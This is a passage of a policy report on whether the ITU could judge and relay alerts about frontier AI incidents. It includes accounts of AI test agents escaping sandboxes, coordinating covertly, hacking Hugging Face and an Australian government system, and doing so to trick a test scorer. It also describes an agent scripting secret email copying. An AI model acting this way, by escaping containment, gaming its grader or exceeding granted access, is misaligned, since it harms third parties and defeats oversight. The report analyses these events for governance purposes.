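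At the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest, Brazil argued for a larger ITU role. It proposed revising Resolution 130 and shortening its title to "Cybersecurity" (ITU, 2022). *Internationale Telekommunikations-Regeln* (Ermert) reports that Abraão Balbino e Silva of the Brazilian regulator argued that poorer countries, unlike industrialised ones, would benefit from a common strategy developed at the ITU. He said they had technical defences but no overall plan, and that a deal might take a big worldwide incident. The conference rejected a larger regulatory role for the ITU. Jim Paterson, a South African delegate, negotiated a small compromise under which the ITU Council would consider whether to update the organisation's 2007 cybersecurity agenda.

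Balbino e Silva makes a stronger case that the need exists than that the ITU should meet it. A common strategy would not have put anyone on duty in Kestria at 04:40. The ITU also does not list Brazil among the countries that have had an assessment, so Brazil was speaking largely for others. African governments have a more direct interest, with 33 countries on that list. Before PP-26, the African Telecommunications Union (ATU, 2026) named the ITU's role in cybersecurity among its main issues, and by the end of April it had made cybersecurity one of its 12 priority areas. Some European members also asked for help, proposing a regional initiative on cybersecurity at a meeting in Budapest in February 2025, according to the ITU's *WTDC 25 Provisional Final Report* (2025).

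Advocates of a larger role can point to little from PP-26 so far. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) does not list cybersecurity as a separate priority, though delegates may have revised Resolution 130 without the ITU announcing it. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, whom members re-elected with 164 of 173 votes, lists promoting cybersecurity among her second-term priorities, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). She could add AI cases to the drills and assessments under the existing resolutions, since governments have already asked for both.

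## Could the ITU judge a frontier AI incident?

National response teams can pass on a warning and help operators act on it, but first somebody has to work out what an AI system has done and how dangerous it still is. The best-documented case of this kind is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which involved frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time). Two companies and several outside experts needed weeks to understand it.

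### The incident and its dates

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes testing how well its models could attack vulnerable software. The agents were supposed to work separately in closed test environments, but they got onto the internet, exchanged messages and broke into other companies' systems to look for ways to pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained limited private data and credentials. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. No human directed the individual steps, and OpenAI says its customers were not affected.

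| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | An unusually automated attacker had got in |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity | Nothing |
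| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The source of the attack |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published separate reports | Much of what the agents did and why |
| 21 September | The UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief | An international assessment |

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI found out almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

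An alert desk that had heard from both companies could have made the same connection. It would have had Hugging Face's report from 16 July and OpenAI's from 19 July at the earliest, saving about a day. To save more time, it would have needed to know what OpenAI's staff saw in late May. But the managers who handled a related security problem at OpenAI on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' messages were, so OpenAI would probably not have reported them.

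The desk would also have struggled to grade the event. On 16 July the agents were still active on OpenAI's network, and they continued until 19 July, but nobody knew that yet, including OpenAI. The breach would have looked as if it was already over.

### What the investigators needed

Hugging Face had its own logs but needed a capable AI model to analyze the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that it first tried models from Anthropic, another US developer, but their safety rules blocked much of the work. The team switched to an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese company. An alert desk would need to arrange access to a suitable model beforehand, either through an agreement with a developer or by running an open model on its own computers, which would keep a victim's logs on site.

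OpenAI investigated its own systems with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. To study the agents' behaviour, it let in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

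Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, published a summary under the same title. OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works on a problem. The investigators could tell from this text why agents had joined the attack, whereas Hugging Face's server logs would have shown only what the agents did. Agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

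OpenAI had quarantined the main model after the incident, so the team could not question it, and nobody could repeat the test with one condition changed to see whether the agents would behave differently. METR wants future investigations to go further. According to The Decoder, it has called for companies to log such incidents and examine what "motives" lay behind the worst ones and how training produced those motives, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work.

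Three people could not read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they used AI models to analyse them. The computing was worth about US$400,000 at list prices, and OpenAI paid for it. The models were similar to the ones under investigation, and the agents' reasoning often swayed their conclusions. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. An organisation without experts could buy the same tools but would have nobody to notice their errors.

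OpenAI also limited the investigators to examining the agents' behaviour around the attack on Hugging Face. They could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how far the intrusion had spread. They took no payment from OpenAI, and METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Even so, their report came out 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

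An alert cannot wait that long, but it also does not need that much. In the first hours, a duty officer has to judge whether the attack is still going on, who else it could reach and what they should do. People get better at making these quick judgments on thin evidence by doing full investigations. OpenAI's own staff first got the type of event partly wrong. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned" strategies, ones that conflict with what people intended, to solve hard tasks.

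### The ITU's AI standards

The ITU often points to its AI standards as evidence of expertise. In November 2025 it told a UN commission that it had over 470 AI standards, published or in development (ITU, 2025). The Secretary-General's report to the Council in March 2026 also gives a figure of over 470, but for "AI standards and related publications". Unless the ITU changed how it counts, the total barely moved in four months. Neither figure shows how many standards are finished.

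The subjects of the work described in the two documents matter more than the total, so the table sorts that work by how much it would help someone judge an event like the one in July.

| Relevance to frontier AI safety | ITU work | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | Study Group 17: security threats to AI agents, trust frameworks and identity management for agents | Shared terms, and perhaps a way to tell whose agent is whose |
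| Some | Study Group 13: communication between AI agents, and a benchmark for generative AI in telecommunications | Knowledge of how agents behave inside networks |
| Some | Study Group 11: methods for monitoring machine learning | Signs that an AI tool in a network is failing |
| Some | Joint papers with other standards bodies on detecting deepfakes | Help with forged audio or video in an emergency |
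| Little | Study Groups 2, 5, 12, 20 and 21: network management, environmental impact, speech quality, smart cities, image coding and robots | Mostly AI as a product or tool |
| Little | Radio study groups: spectrum monitoring, radio-wave propagation and broadcasting | Better use of AI in radio |

Study Group 21, which works on image coding and other multimedia subjects, has more than 150 AI-related recommendations. If these are among the ITU's 470 AI standards, the group produced about a third of them. Its work is useful engineering, but it would not help anyone decide whether a model had escaped its developer's control.

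The work of Study Group 17 is closer, although it is new and the ITU describes the standards as "emerging". If identity management gave every agent a verifiable identity, a victim might trace the agent responsible to its operator within minutes. This would work for any agent, faulty or not, that showed its real identity. But if an agent used stolen credentials, as some did in July, the victim would trace it to the wrong person.

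None of the listed work involves testing frontier models or investigating what one has done. Neither does the rest of the AI programme in the Secretary-General's report, which includes the AI for Good summit, training courses, toolkits for assessing how ready a country is to use AI, and an online directory of more than 800 UN projects on AI. An academic advisory body on emerging technologies is writing a report on subjects including artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Its members might be able to give advice, though the ITU set the group up to write reports, not to respond to emergencies.

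Probably almost no ITU staff could judge a frontier AI incident. The ITU has more than 40 AI "curators" but has not published how many AI safety specialists it has. Some of the staff who support Study Group 17 surely understand cybersecurity well, but they help members draft standards, and none of the ITU's documents describes them reading a model's logs.

### Developers, institutes and the UN's panel

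AI developers know the most about incidents involving their models. OpenAI had the transcripts, the models and the people who trained them, and it could stop the agents. Even so, its staff took more than a week to notice the attack, and they had not understood the signs in May. Developers also have a commercial interest in what outsiders hear. In the United States, where OpenAI is based, reporting such incidents was still voluntary after the attack, as a congressman who wants to change this complained to The Indian Express.

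*'Significant loss of control'* in the Hindustan Times describes another incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026, a few weeks after it happened. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that this was a side effect of training but was not certain. The delay did no harm because nothing was sent, but an alert service would still depend on the developer to recognise urgent cases.

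National AI safety institutes are the closest thing governments have to judges of frontier AI. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Because their staff know before an incident what a model can do, they are better placed to guess what it might do next. But an institute's access usually depends on agreements with developers, who can withhold logs unless national law requires disclosure. The outside researchers who published on the July incident came from non-profits.

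The institutes also leave out most ITU members. The founders of their international network covered 35 countries, counting the European Union as its 27 member states, so 159 of the ITU's 194 members were outside it, including China and India. If the institutes judged incidents, many governments would have to trust findings from a small group of mostly wealthy countries.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is much broader, with experts from all regions. The ITU helped select them as part of the Panel's secretariat. The Panel published its first brief, on the Hugging Face incident, on 21 September 2026, 26 days after the outside investigators reported.

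The Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* relies on what others had published. According to its web page, it draws on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. It makes no recommendations, because the Panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", according to its preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). An alert is prescriptive because it tells people to do something.

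The brief is still useful for an alert service. As quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, it lists simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The Panel also found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which supports the case for some kind of international desk. But the Panel did not propose that the ITU or any other body run one.

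Other experts dispute the Panel's reading of the case. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of the model, and so turned a question of liability into a technical puzzle. They also criticise the Panel as opaque. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, because the Panel's press release gives neglected cybersecurity basics as the immediate lesson. But the Panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

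An alert service could not ignore the dispute over the cause, because the cause affects who needs a warning. If OpenAI had run its tests carelessly, the warning would concern OpenAI's systems and whatever its agents had reached. If the cause lay in how companies train agents, every developer using similar methods would also need a warning, as would the operators of systems those agents could reach. Experts were still arguing about the cause in October, three months after the break-in, so an officer in Geneva could not have settled it in July and should not have tried to.

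The Panel could hardly judge emergencies for the service. It produces annual reports and thematic briefs on non-military AI, and these will feed into the next UN dialogue on AI governance, in New York in May 2027, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Its members could help with slower work, such as reviewing a severity scale before the service opened or checking past alerts for mistakes.

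Some governments are interested in a new body. On the day the brief came out, 22 countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call to build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI reached certain levels of capability. Such an institution could judge incidents and leave the ITU to send the alerts, but so far it is only an idea.

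### Passing on other people's judgments

A supporter of an ITU alert service could argue that the host does not need to be an expert. Outside engineers already write the ITU's standards in its study groups, and its radio office relies on national monitoring stations to trace shortwave interference. For AI, the ITU could forward findings that others had certified.

The OECD already publishes judgments about AI incidents without vouching for them. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, has a summary written by AI and a notice that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. According to the summary, nobody stole customer data. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction six days after the date on the entry, adding findings about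 customers' content. The notice may protect the OECD from blame, but it would do little for a customer who had read the summary and decided there was nothing to check.

The comparison with study groups is also weaker than it looks, because a study group has a year or more to work and its members include rival companies that can correct one another. During an emergency, one developer may hold all the evidence, and the ITU would have hours to find someone who can check it.

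The relay would have worked fairly well in July, though. On 16 July the ITU could have forwarded Hugging Face's notice, marked "source unknown", without a certificate, because a company has little reason to invent a breach of its own systems. OpenAI's admission needed no certificate either, since it was against OpenAI's interest. The ITU could have passed on both the same day.

Certification is hardest to get when a developer denies an accusation, which is also when recipients need it most. Suppose a government reports that a foreign company's AI agents are inside its power grid, and the company denies it. An institute asked to certify the report would need the company's logs, which the company may refuse to release.

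Even with good certifiers, the ITU would have to choose whose certificates to accept, and members would fight over the list. If the list included only the institutes in the existing network, China could object that its experts had no say. If every member could nominate a certifier, a government could have its own agency certify an accusation against a rival. A workable rule might require two certifiers from countries that are not close allies, although finding two at night would slow the alert.

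The ITU would also have to decide how long to wait for a reply and what to do if the certifiers disagreed. After two hours without a reply, it could hold the report or send it marked as unconfirmed. Either choice involves judging the danger, which takes expertise the ITU was not supposed to need. Members could reduce the problem by agreeing on a rule in advance, such as sending unconfirmed reports to government contact points but never to the public. Somebody would still have to decide who else was at risk, and a certificate about one company's servers might not include that information.

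Members could also agree in writing to divide responsibility for a false alarm, with the certifier answering for the facts and the ITU for sending the message to the right people and correcting it quickly. This would be fair, but governments and the press would probably ignore this division because the ITU's name would be at the top of the message. After the Flame warning in 2012, critics attacked Kaspersky's analysis and the ITU's motives together.

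A company wrongly named in an alert could hardly sue the ITU, so it would sue the certifier instead. A small non-profit could not survive many such lawsuits, and even a government institute would have lawyers check its wording before it issued a finding. Certifiers would want protection from lawsuits before they joined, and without it they would write cautious findings or deliver them late.

A mistaken alert could also harm people who had no part in the incident. On 30 July Hugging Face corrected its account of third parties to make clear that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the test OpenAI had been running, had played no part in OpenAI's use of it. An ITU alert based on the earlier version could have gone to 194 governments, and the correction would have had to reach all of them.

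The ITU would be more clearly at fault for a late alert than for a false one. If an institute certified a danger at midnight and the ITU held the message until morning to get a second opinion, the ITU could not blame the institute for the delay.

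## Would governments and AI companies report to the ITU?

An alert service with good certifiers and clear rules would still fail if nobody reported to it. The ITU starts with an advantage because its 194 member states include almost every government, and its more than 1,000 other members include many of the companies that run the world's networks. Its AI for Good week in July 2026 drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries.

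The ITU also reaches countries that other AI meetings leave out. It helps run the secretariat of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was first held the same month. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. For some of these governments, the ITU may be the only organisation working on AI whose staff they already know.

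The AI for Good week also launched a Global Commission. Such a commission can advise governments and bring company executives together with ministers, but it is not backed by a treaty and cannot require anyone to report. High attendance at AI for Good is weak evidence that governments and companies would report voluntarily, since companies mostly go there to show what their products do well.

### What membership requires of a company

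A company pays at least CHF 31,800 a year to join the ITU's standards sector, and usually needs its home government's approval. Microsoft, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, which build AI models alongside many other products, have worked in that sector on subjects such as video coding and cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell AI and run no telephone networks or satellites, so they have less to gain from joining.

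ITU membership would not require any of them to report an incident. Sector Members pay their fees and follow the rules of the meetings they attend. The ITU expects companies that work on its standards to declare patents that others would have to use to follow a draft standard, but it doesn't ask them to declare faults in their products.

The ITU's treaties apply to companies only through governments. Article 6 of the ITU Constitution requires member states to make the telecommunications operators they authorise follow the rules if those operators serve international customers or have transmitters that can cause harmful interference. Most AI developers are not such operators, so governments would have to accept a new duty to report AI emergencies and then pass national laws requiring developers to report to them.

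### Reporting laws in Europe and the United States

Some of those national laws already exist. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign, sets specific deadlines. After learning that their model was probably involved, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

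Article 73 sets similar limits for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices and recruitment tools. Their providers report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so these reports will be rare for now.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

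California's definition of an incident is narrow. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI lost control of its agents for days, but the break-in at Hugging Face may well have fallen outside the law because it injured nobody.

None of these laws requires the recipient to warn other countries. California may share reports with its legislature, its governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but not with foreign governments. A Californian report would therefore have to go through the federal government to reach the ITU, and state or federal officials could decide not to pass it on. The obstacle is smaller in Europe, where one of the EU's 27 national governments would have to send the message because the EU is not an ITU member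 state.

### The US–China channel

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a "bilateral communication channel" between their governments for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

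The announcement left out most of what an official would need to use the channel. It gave no starting date, did not explain which incidents would justify a message and did not list the information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

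Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement of this. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that officials had set another round of AI talks for 27 November. The outcome of those talks is not yet known.

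In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues that the planned channel depends on both governments first requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and find technical staff to do it. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

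The break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test if the victim had been Chinese, but it might not have met Chan's. An ITU service would also have to choose between these tests, but with 194 governments involved instead of two.

The channel also depends on the two countries' wider relationship. Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the first round of talks, and officials prepare later rounds through the trade negotiation process, according to UDN. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. If the trade talks broke down, the AI channel might stop too, just when each side was most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. By contrast, the ITU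 kept handling interference complaints between Russia and Ukraine during their war, although with little success.

Still, two governments with a bilateral line can agree on a reporting threshold faster than the ITU's 194 member states can, and each may share details with the other that it would never send to every member. For an incident that involves only those two governments, the ITU would add little.

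### The call from Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The summit closed with a more modest call for governments to begin discussions on such a framework, according to dpa-AFX.

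It is unclear how the framework would handle incidents. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* includes cross-border reporting of serious incidents among its aims. WAM (2026), the United Arab Emirates' news agency, reports that Guterres spoke in his opening speech of sharing lessons from serious incidents. Those lessons could be shared a year after the event. Noroeste's list of the framework's contents includes testing, transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, but not incident reports. None of these accounts names an organisation that would receive such reports.

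Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. According to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, he described it as a structure countries could use to build their own safety arrangements. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

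The timetable would still suit the ITU. If governments agreed by November 2027 that they should report serious incidents to one another, the ITU Council could offer at its 2028 session to keep the list of contacts, without waiting for the 2030 Plenipotentiary Conference.

| Channel | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | One government | The other government | "Promptly", with no published deadline | Political agreement |
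| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developer | European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Yes, with fines |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | National market surveillance authority | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, once the postponed rules apply |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, with penalties of up to US$1 million |
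| New York, RAISE Act | Large developer | State authorities | 72 hours | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Bridgetown framework | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided | No |

All the binding reporting duties fall on companies, which report to regulators in Europe or the United States. Only the US–China channel is built to carry warnings from one government to another, and it connects only those two governments.

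### The Medicare files

A country that none of these channels serves may learn of an incident late, as Australia did in 2026. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government system for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. Australia's prime minister made it public in New York on 23 September, the day the UN Security Council met to discuss the risks of frontier AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

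An ITU channel would not have prevented the intrusion. News of the earlier scans of the UN trade agency's site might have warned other statistics offices, but nobody had reported the scans yet.

A good channel could most plausibly have changed the date of discovery. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The ITU could have sent every government a notice that day, advising them to search their logs back to the spring for similar traffic. With a list of the addresses and methods the agents used, Australian officials might have found the opened files before the end of July. But OpenAI would have had to hand over the list within days, while it was still working out what its agents had done. Without the list, officials would have had to look for something odd among the ordinary visitors to a statistics site.

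The ITU would have done less to shorten the delay between August and 10 September. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australians, depending on the day in August. It must have had a way to reach them, since Australia has a well-known cyber agency with a public reporting line. It may have spent the time confirming what the agent had opened, or having lawyers review the message. Having the ITU as a second place to report would not have sped up either task, but a legal deadline might have.

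It is unclear whether existing laws would have imposed that deadline. California's law covers few incidents that cause no injury. The European code treats a cyberattack as a serious breach, so its five-day limit might have applied, but the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office in Brussels. The office could then have told the Australian government, but it had no obligation to.

Between 10 and 23 September, Australia knew about the intrusion and most other governments probably did not. An ITU service could have helped during this period without any cooperation from OpenAI. On 11 September, Australian officials could have sent every member a restricted notice describing what the agent had opened and how it got in, giving health ministries elsewhere 12 extra days to check their own systems. Australia might still have preferred to tell a few allies first and fix the weakness before 193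 other governments heard about it.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Developers would worry first about revealing secrets, since a useful incident report may describe how a company tests its models and what its safeguards failed to catch. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the EU binds its officials to confidentiality. But the ITU answers to 194 governments, so American developers would assume that anything they sent it could reach the Chinese government, and Chinese developers would assume the same about the US government.

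Members could reduce this problem by asking for less information. An operator who has to disconnect a server doesn't need the developer's logs. The ITU could accept a short message about what to look for and what to do, while the evidence stayed with the developer's national authority. The ITU would then have to trust that authority's account.

Liability is a harder problem, because an early report can become evidence in a lawsuit. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said yes when asked in Bridgetown whether an AI lab should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country. Making the lab pay is fair to the bank's customers, but it also gives the lab's lawyers a reason to delay reporting the hack until they know whether anyone in Barbados has noticed it.

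One way round this is to waive penalties for those who report their own mistakes, as aviation does. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, the space agency. If the mistake was unintentional and they report it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The ITU could not make AI developers a similar offer because it has no penalties to waive. National regulators would have to do so, perhaps by reducing fines for developers that report promptly to the ITU. Victims could still sue, so this would remove only part of developers' fear of reporting.

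Governments have their own reasons not to report incidents. If a government reported that a model had broken into a particular kind of industrial control system, rivals would learn what the model can do and that the system is vulnerable. Officials would want to repair their own equipment before warning others. If the model was doing secret work for an intelligence agency, they would probably never report the incident. A universal service would therefore receive fewer reports about the incidents that worry governments most, although the US–China channel may have the same problem. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

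Fear of blame also affects governments that have done nothing wrong. South Africa reported the coronavirus variant later named Omicron to the World Health Organization on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. South African officials complained that the world was punishing them for good science. A government that reported a dangerous fault in a model made by one of its own companies could expect other countries to block the model.

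Some governments would certainly want to report. Mottley also wants an emergency off switch, and told the summit that her government should be able to stop using what it has bought as a condition of purchase. A government can use such a switch only if somebody warns it in time. But a developer that warns Barbados could lose customers in dozens of other countries, so it has a strong motive to fix the fault quietly first.

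Companies have some reasons to report. A developer that reports first can at least explain the facts in its own words, which OpenAI failed to do after the scans of the UN trade agency's site. A central service could also save a developer work. If its agents had touched systems in 60 countries, it could send one message to the ITU instead of finding the right office in each country, and no government could complain that another had been told first.

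### What other governments would gain

The US–China channel leaves out 192 ITU members. Even Australia, a close US ally, did not learn about its own files from US-based OpenAI until weeks after the company knew. A smaller country with weaker ties to Washington might have waited longer or heard nothing.

These countries are also the least able to find an intrusion on their own. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports Gill's figures of about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. Six is probably too low, since the ITU's index implies about a dozen national teams in low-income countries. Either way, a small team has little chance of recognising a frontier AI agent in its logs unless somebody tells it what to look for.

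A universal body would also give small states a say in the rules. Mottley complained that they often have no chance to influence rules that affect them. At the ITU, Barbados would have the same vote as the United States on what counts as an incident and who gets the warning, although neither country's vote could make a company in San Francisco report incidents.

Buyers may have more influence over companies than voters do. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit by video that developers should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, before selling in a market. ITU members could adopt a milder version through government contracts. The ITU's development sector could draft a standard clause requiring suppliers to tell the buyer's national contact point, with a copy to the ITU, within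 72 hours of learning that their model has caused serious harm anywhere. Barbados could hardly impose this on OpenAI alone, but a hundred governments using the same clause might, without a treaty or the consent of Washington and Beijing, although a company could still refuse to sell to them.

Victims would be the most likely to report to an ITU service in its first years. A government whose systems an AI agent has entered has less to hide than the agent's developer, and it benefits if another country can explain what happened. These reports would be worth collecting in one place even if they did not name the model, because a health ministry in one region and a bank regulator in another might otherwise never learn that the same agents had entered both their systems.

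## Why do Western governments distrust the ITU?

An ITU alert service would need the cooperation of the United States and its allies, where most leading AI companies outside China have their headquarters. These governments work with the ITU on satellites and radio spectrum without much trouble, but they have distrusted it on internet governance for more than 20 years. They want to keep the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments run the internet together, and they distrust the ITU because only governments vote there. The dispute reached a crisis in Dubai in December 2012.

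### The Dubai conference

The World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT) met to revise the ITU's telecommunication regulations (ITRs), which dated from 1988, when state telephone monopolies carried most international traffic. According to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*, almost 1,600 delegates from 151 member states attended, and governments submitted 1,275 proposals. Many concerned ordinary telephone issues, such as roaming charges and fraud.

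Other proposals would have brought the internet into the treaty. Russia wanted states to have equal rights to manage internet names and addresses, and a right to regulate what it called the national segment of the internet. During the conference it circulated a joint draft with China, Saudi Arabia and several other governments, but withdrew it after somebody leaked the text. European network operators had suggested that companies sending a lot of traffic, such as video sites, should pay the networks that deliver it. Some African and Arab governments liked this idea because their own operators would have earned more.

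Western opposition was firm before the conference opened. In November the European Parliament declared that neither the ITU nor any other single, centralised institution was the right body to regulate the internet. During the conference's first week, the US House of Representatives voted 397 to 0 against ITU control of the internet. *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution* (Ermert, 2012) quotes the American ambassador, Terry Kramer, as saying his country had "not come to this conference in anticipation of a discussion on the internet".

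Even an article on spam was disputed. Supporters wanted governments to act against unwanted bulk email. Opponents feared that officials would have to inspect the content of messages to decide which to block, and that censors could then cite the treaty as justification. Delegates settled on a weak promise to "endeavour" to act and added a sentence stating that the regulations do not address content.

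### A vote that was not a vote

Negotiators had agreed to address the internet in a separate, non-binding resolution to keep the word "internet" out of the treaty, according to *WCIT*, an account by EDRi, an association of European digital rights groups. The resolution, the ITU's *To foster an enabling environment for the greater growth of the Internet* (2012), acknowledges the contributions of all stakeholder groups. It also repeats a UN summit's earlier statement that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance, and invites member states to discuss internet policy at the ITU.

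According to CircleID's *WCIT and Internet Governance* (2012), the ten paragraphs could be read as mostly a summary of language that governments had already accepted elsewhere, which imposed no obligations. They could also be read as a "Trojan Horse" that would let the ITU into internet policy.

At about 1:30 a.m. on 13 December, the chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, asked for a "sense of the room". Delegates raised their name plates, and he declared that the majority had adopted the resolution. Many delegates did not know they were deciding anything, because the ITU's Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, had promised that the conference would decide by consensus. New Zealand, Sweden and Spain recorded reservations.

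Al Ghanim later insisted that "what happened yesterday was not a vote", according to an ITU transcript. New Zealand's delegate said he considered it a vote and asked the conference to record that New Zealand had voted against. Italy's delegate complained in ITU's *Final Transcript* (2012) that most of the room had stayed silent and that the temperature "was not very pleasant".

The conference finally broke down over human rights. Western governments wanted the preamble to commit states to their human rights obligations. Algeria argued that the relevant right within the ITU was access to networks, just as the right to health was the relevant one at the World Health Organization. Others wanted the treaty to recognise that member states had this right of access. Countries under American sanctions, such as Cuba and Sudan, had complained for years that foreign companies cut them off from internet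 services. Two weeks earlier, members had passed a resolution asking states not to block one another's access to public websites (ITU, 2012).

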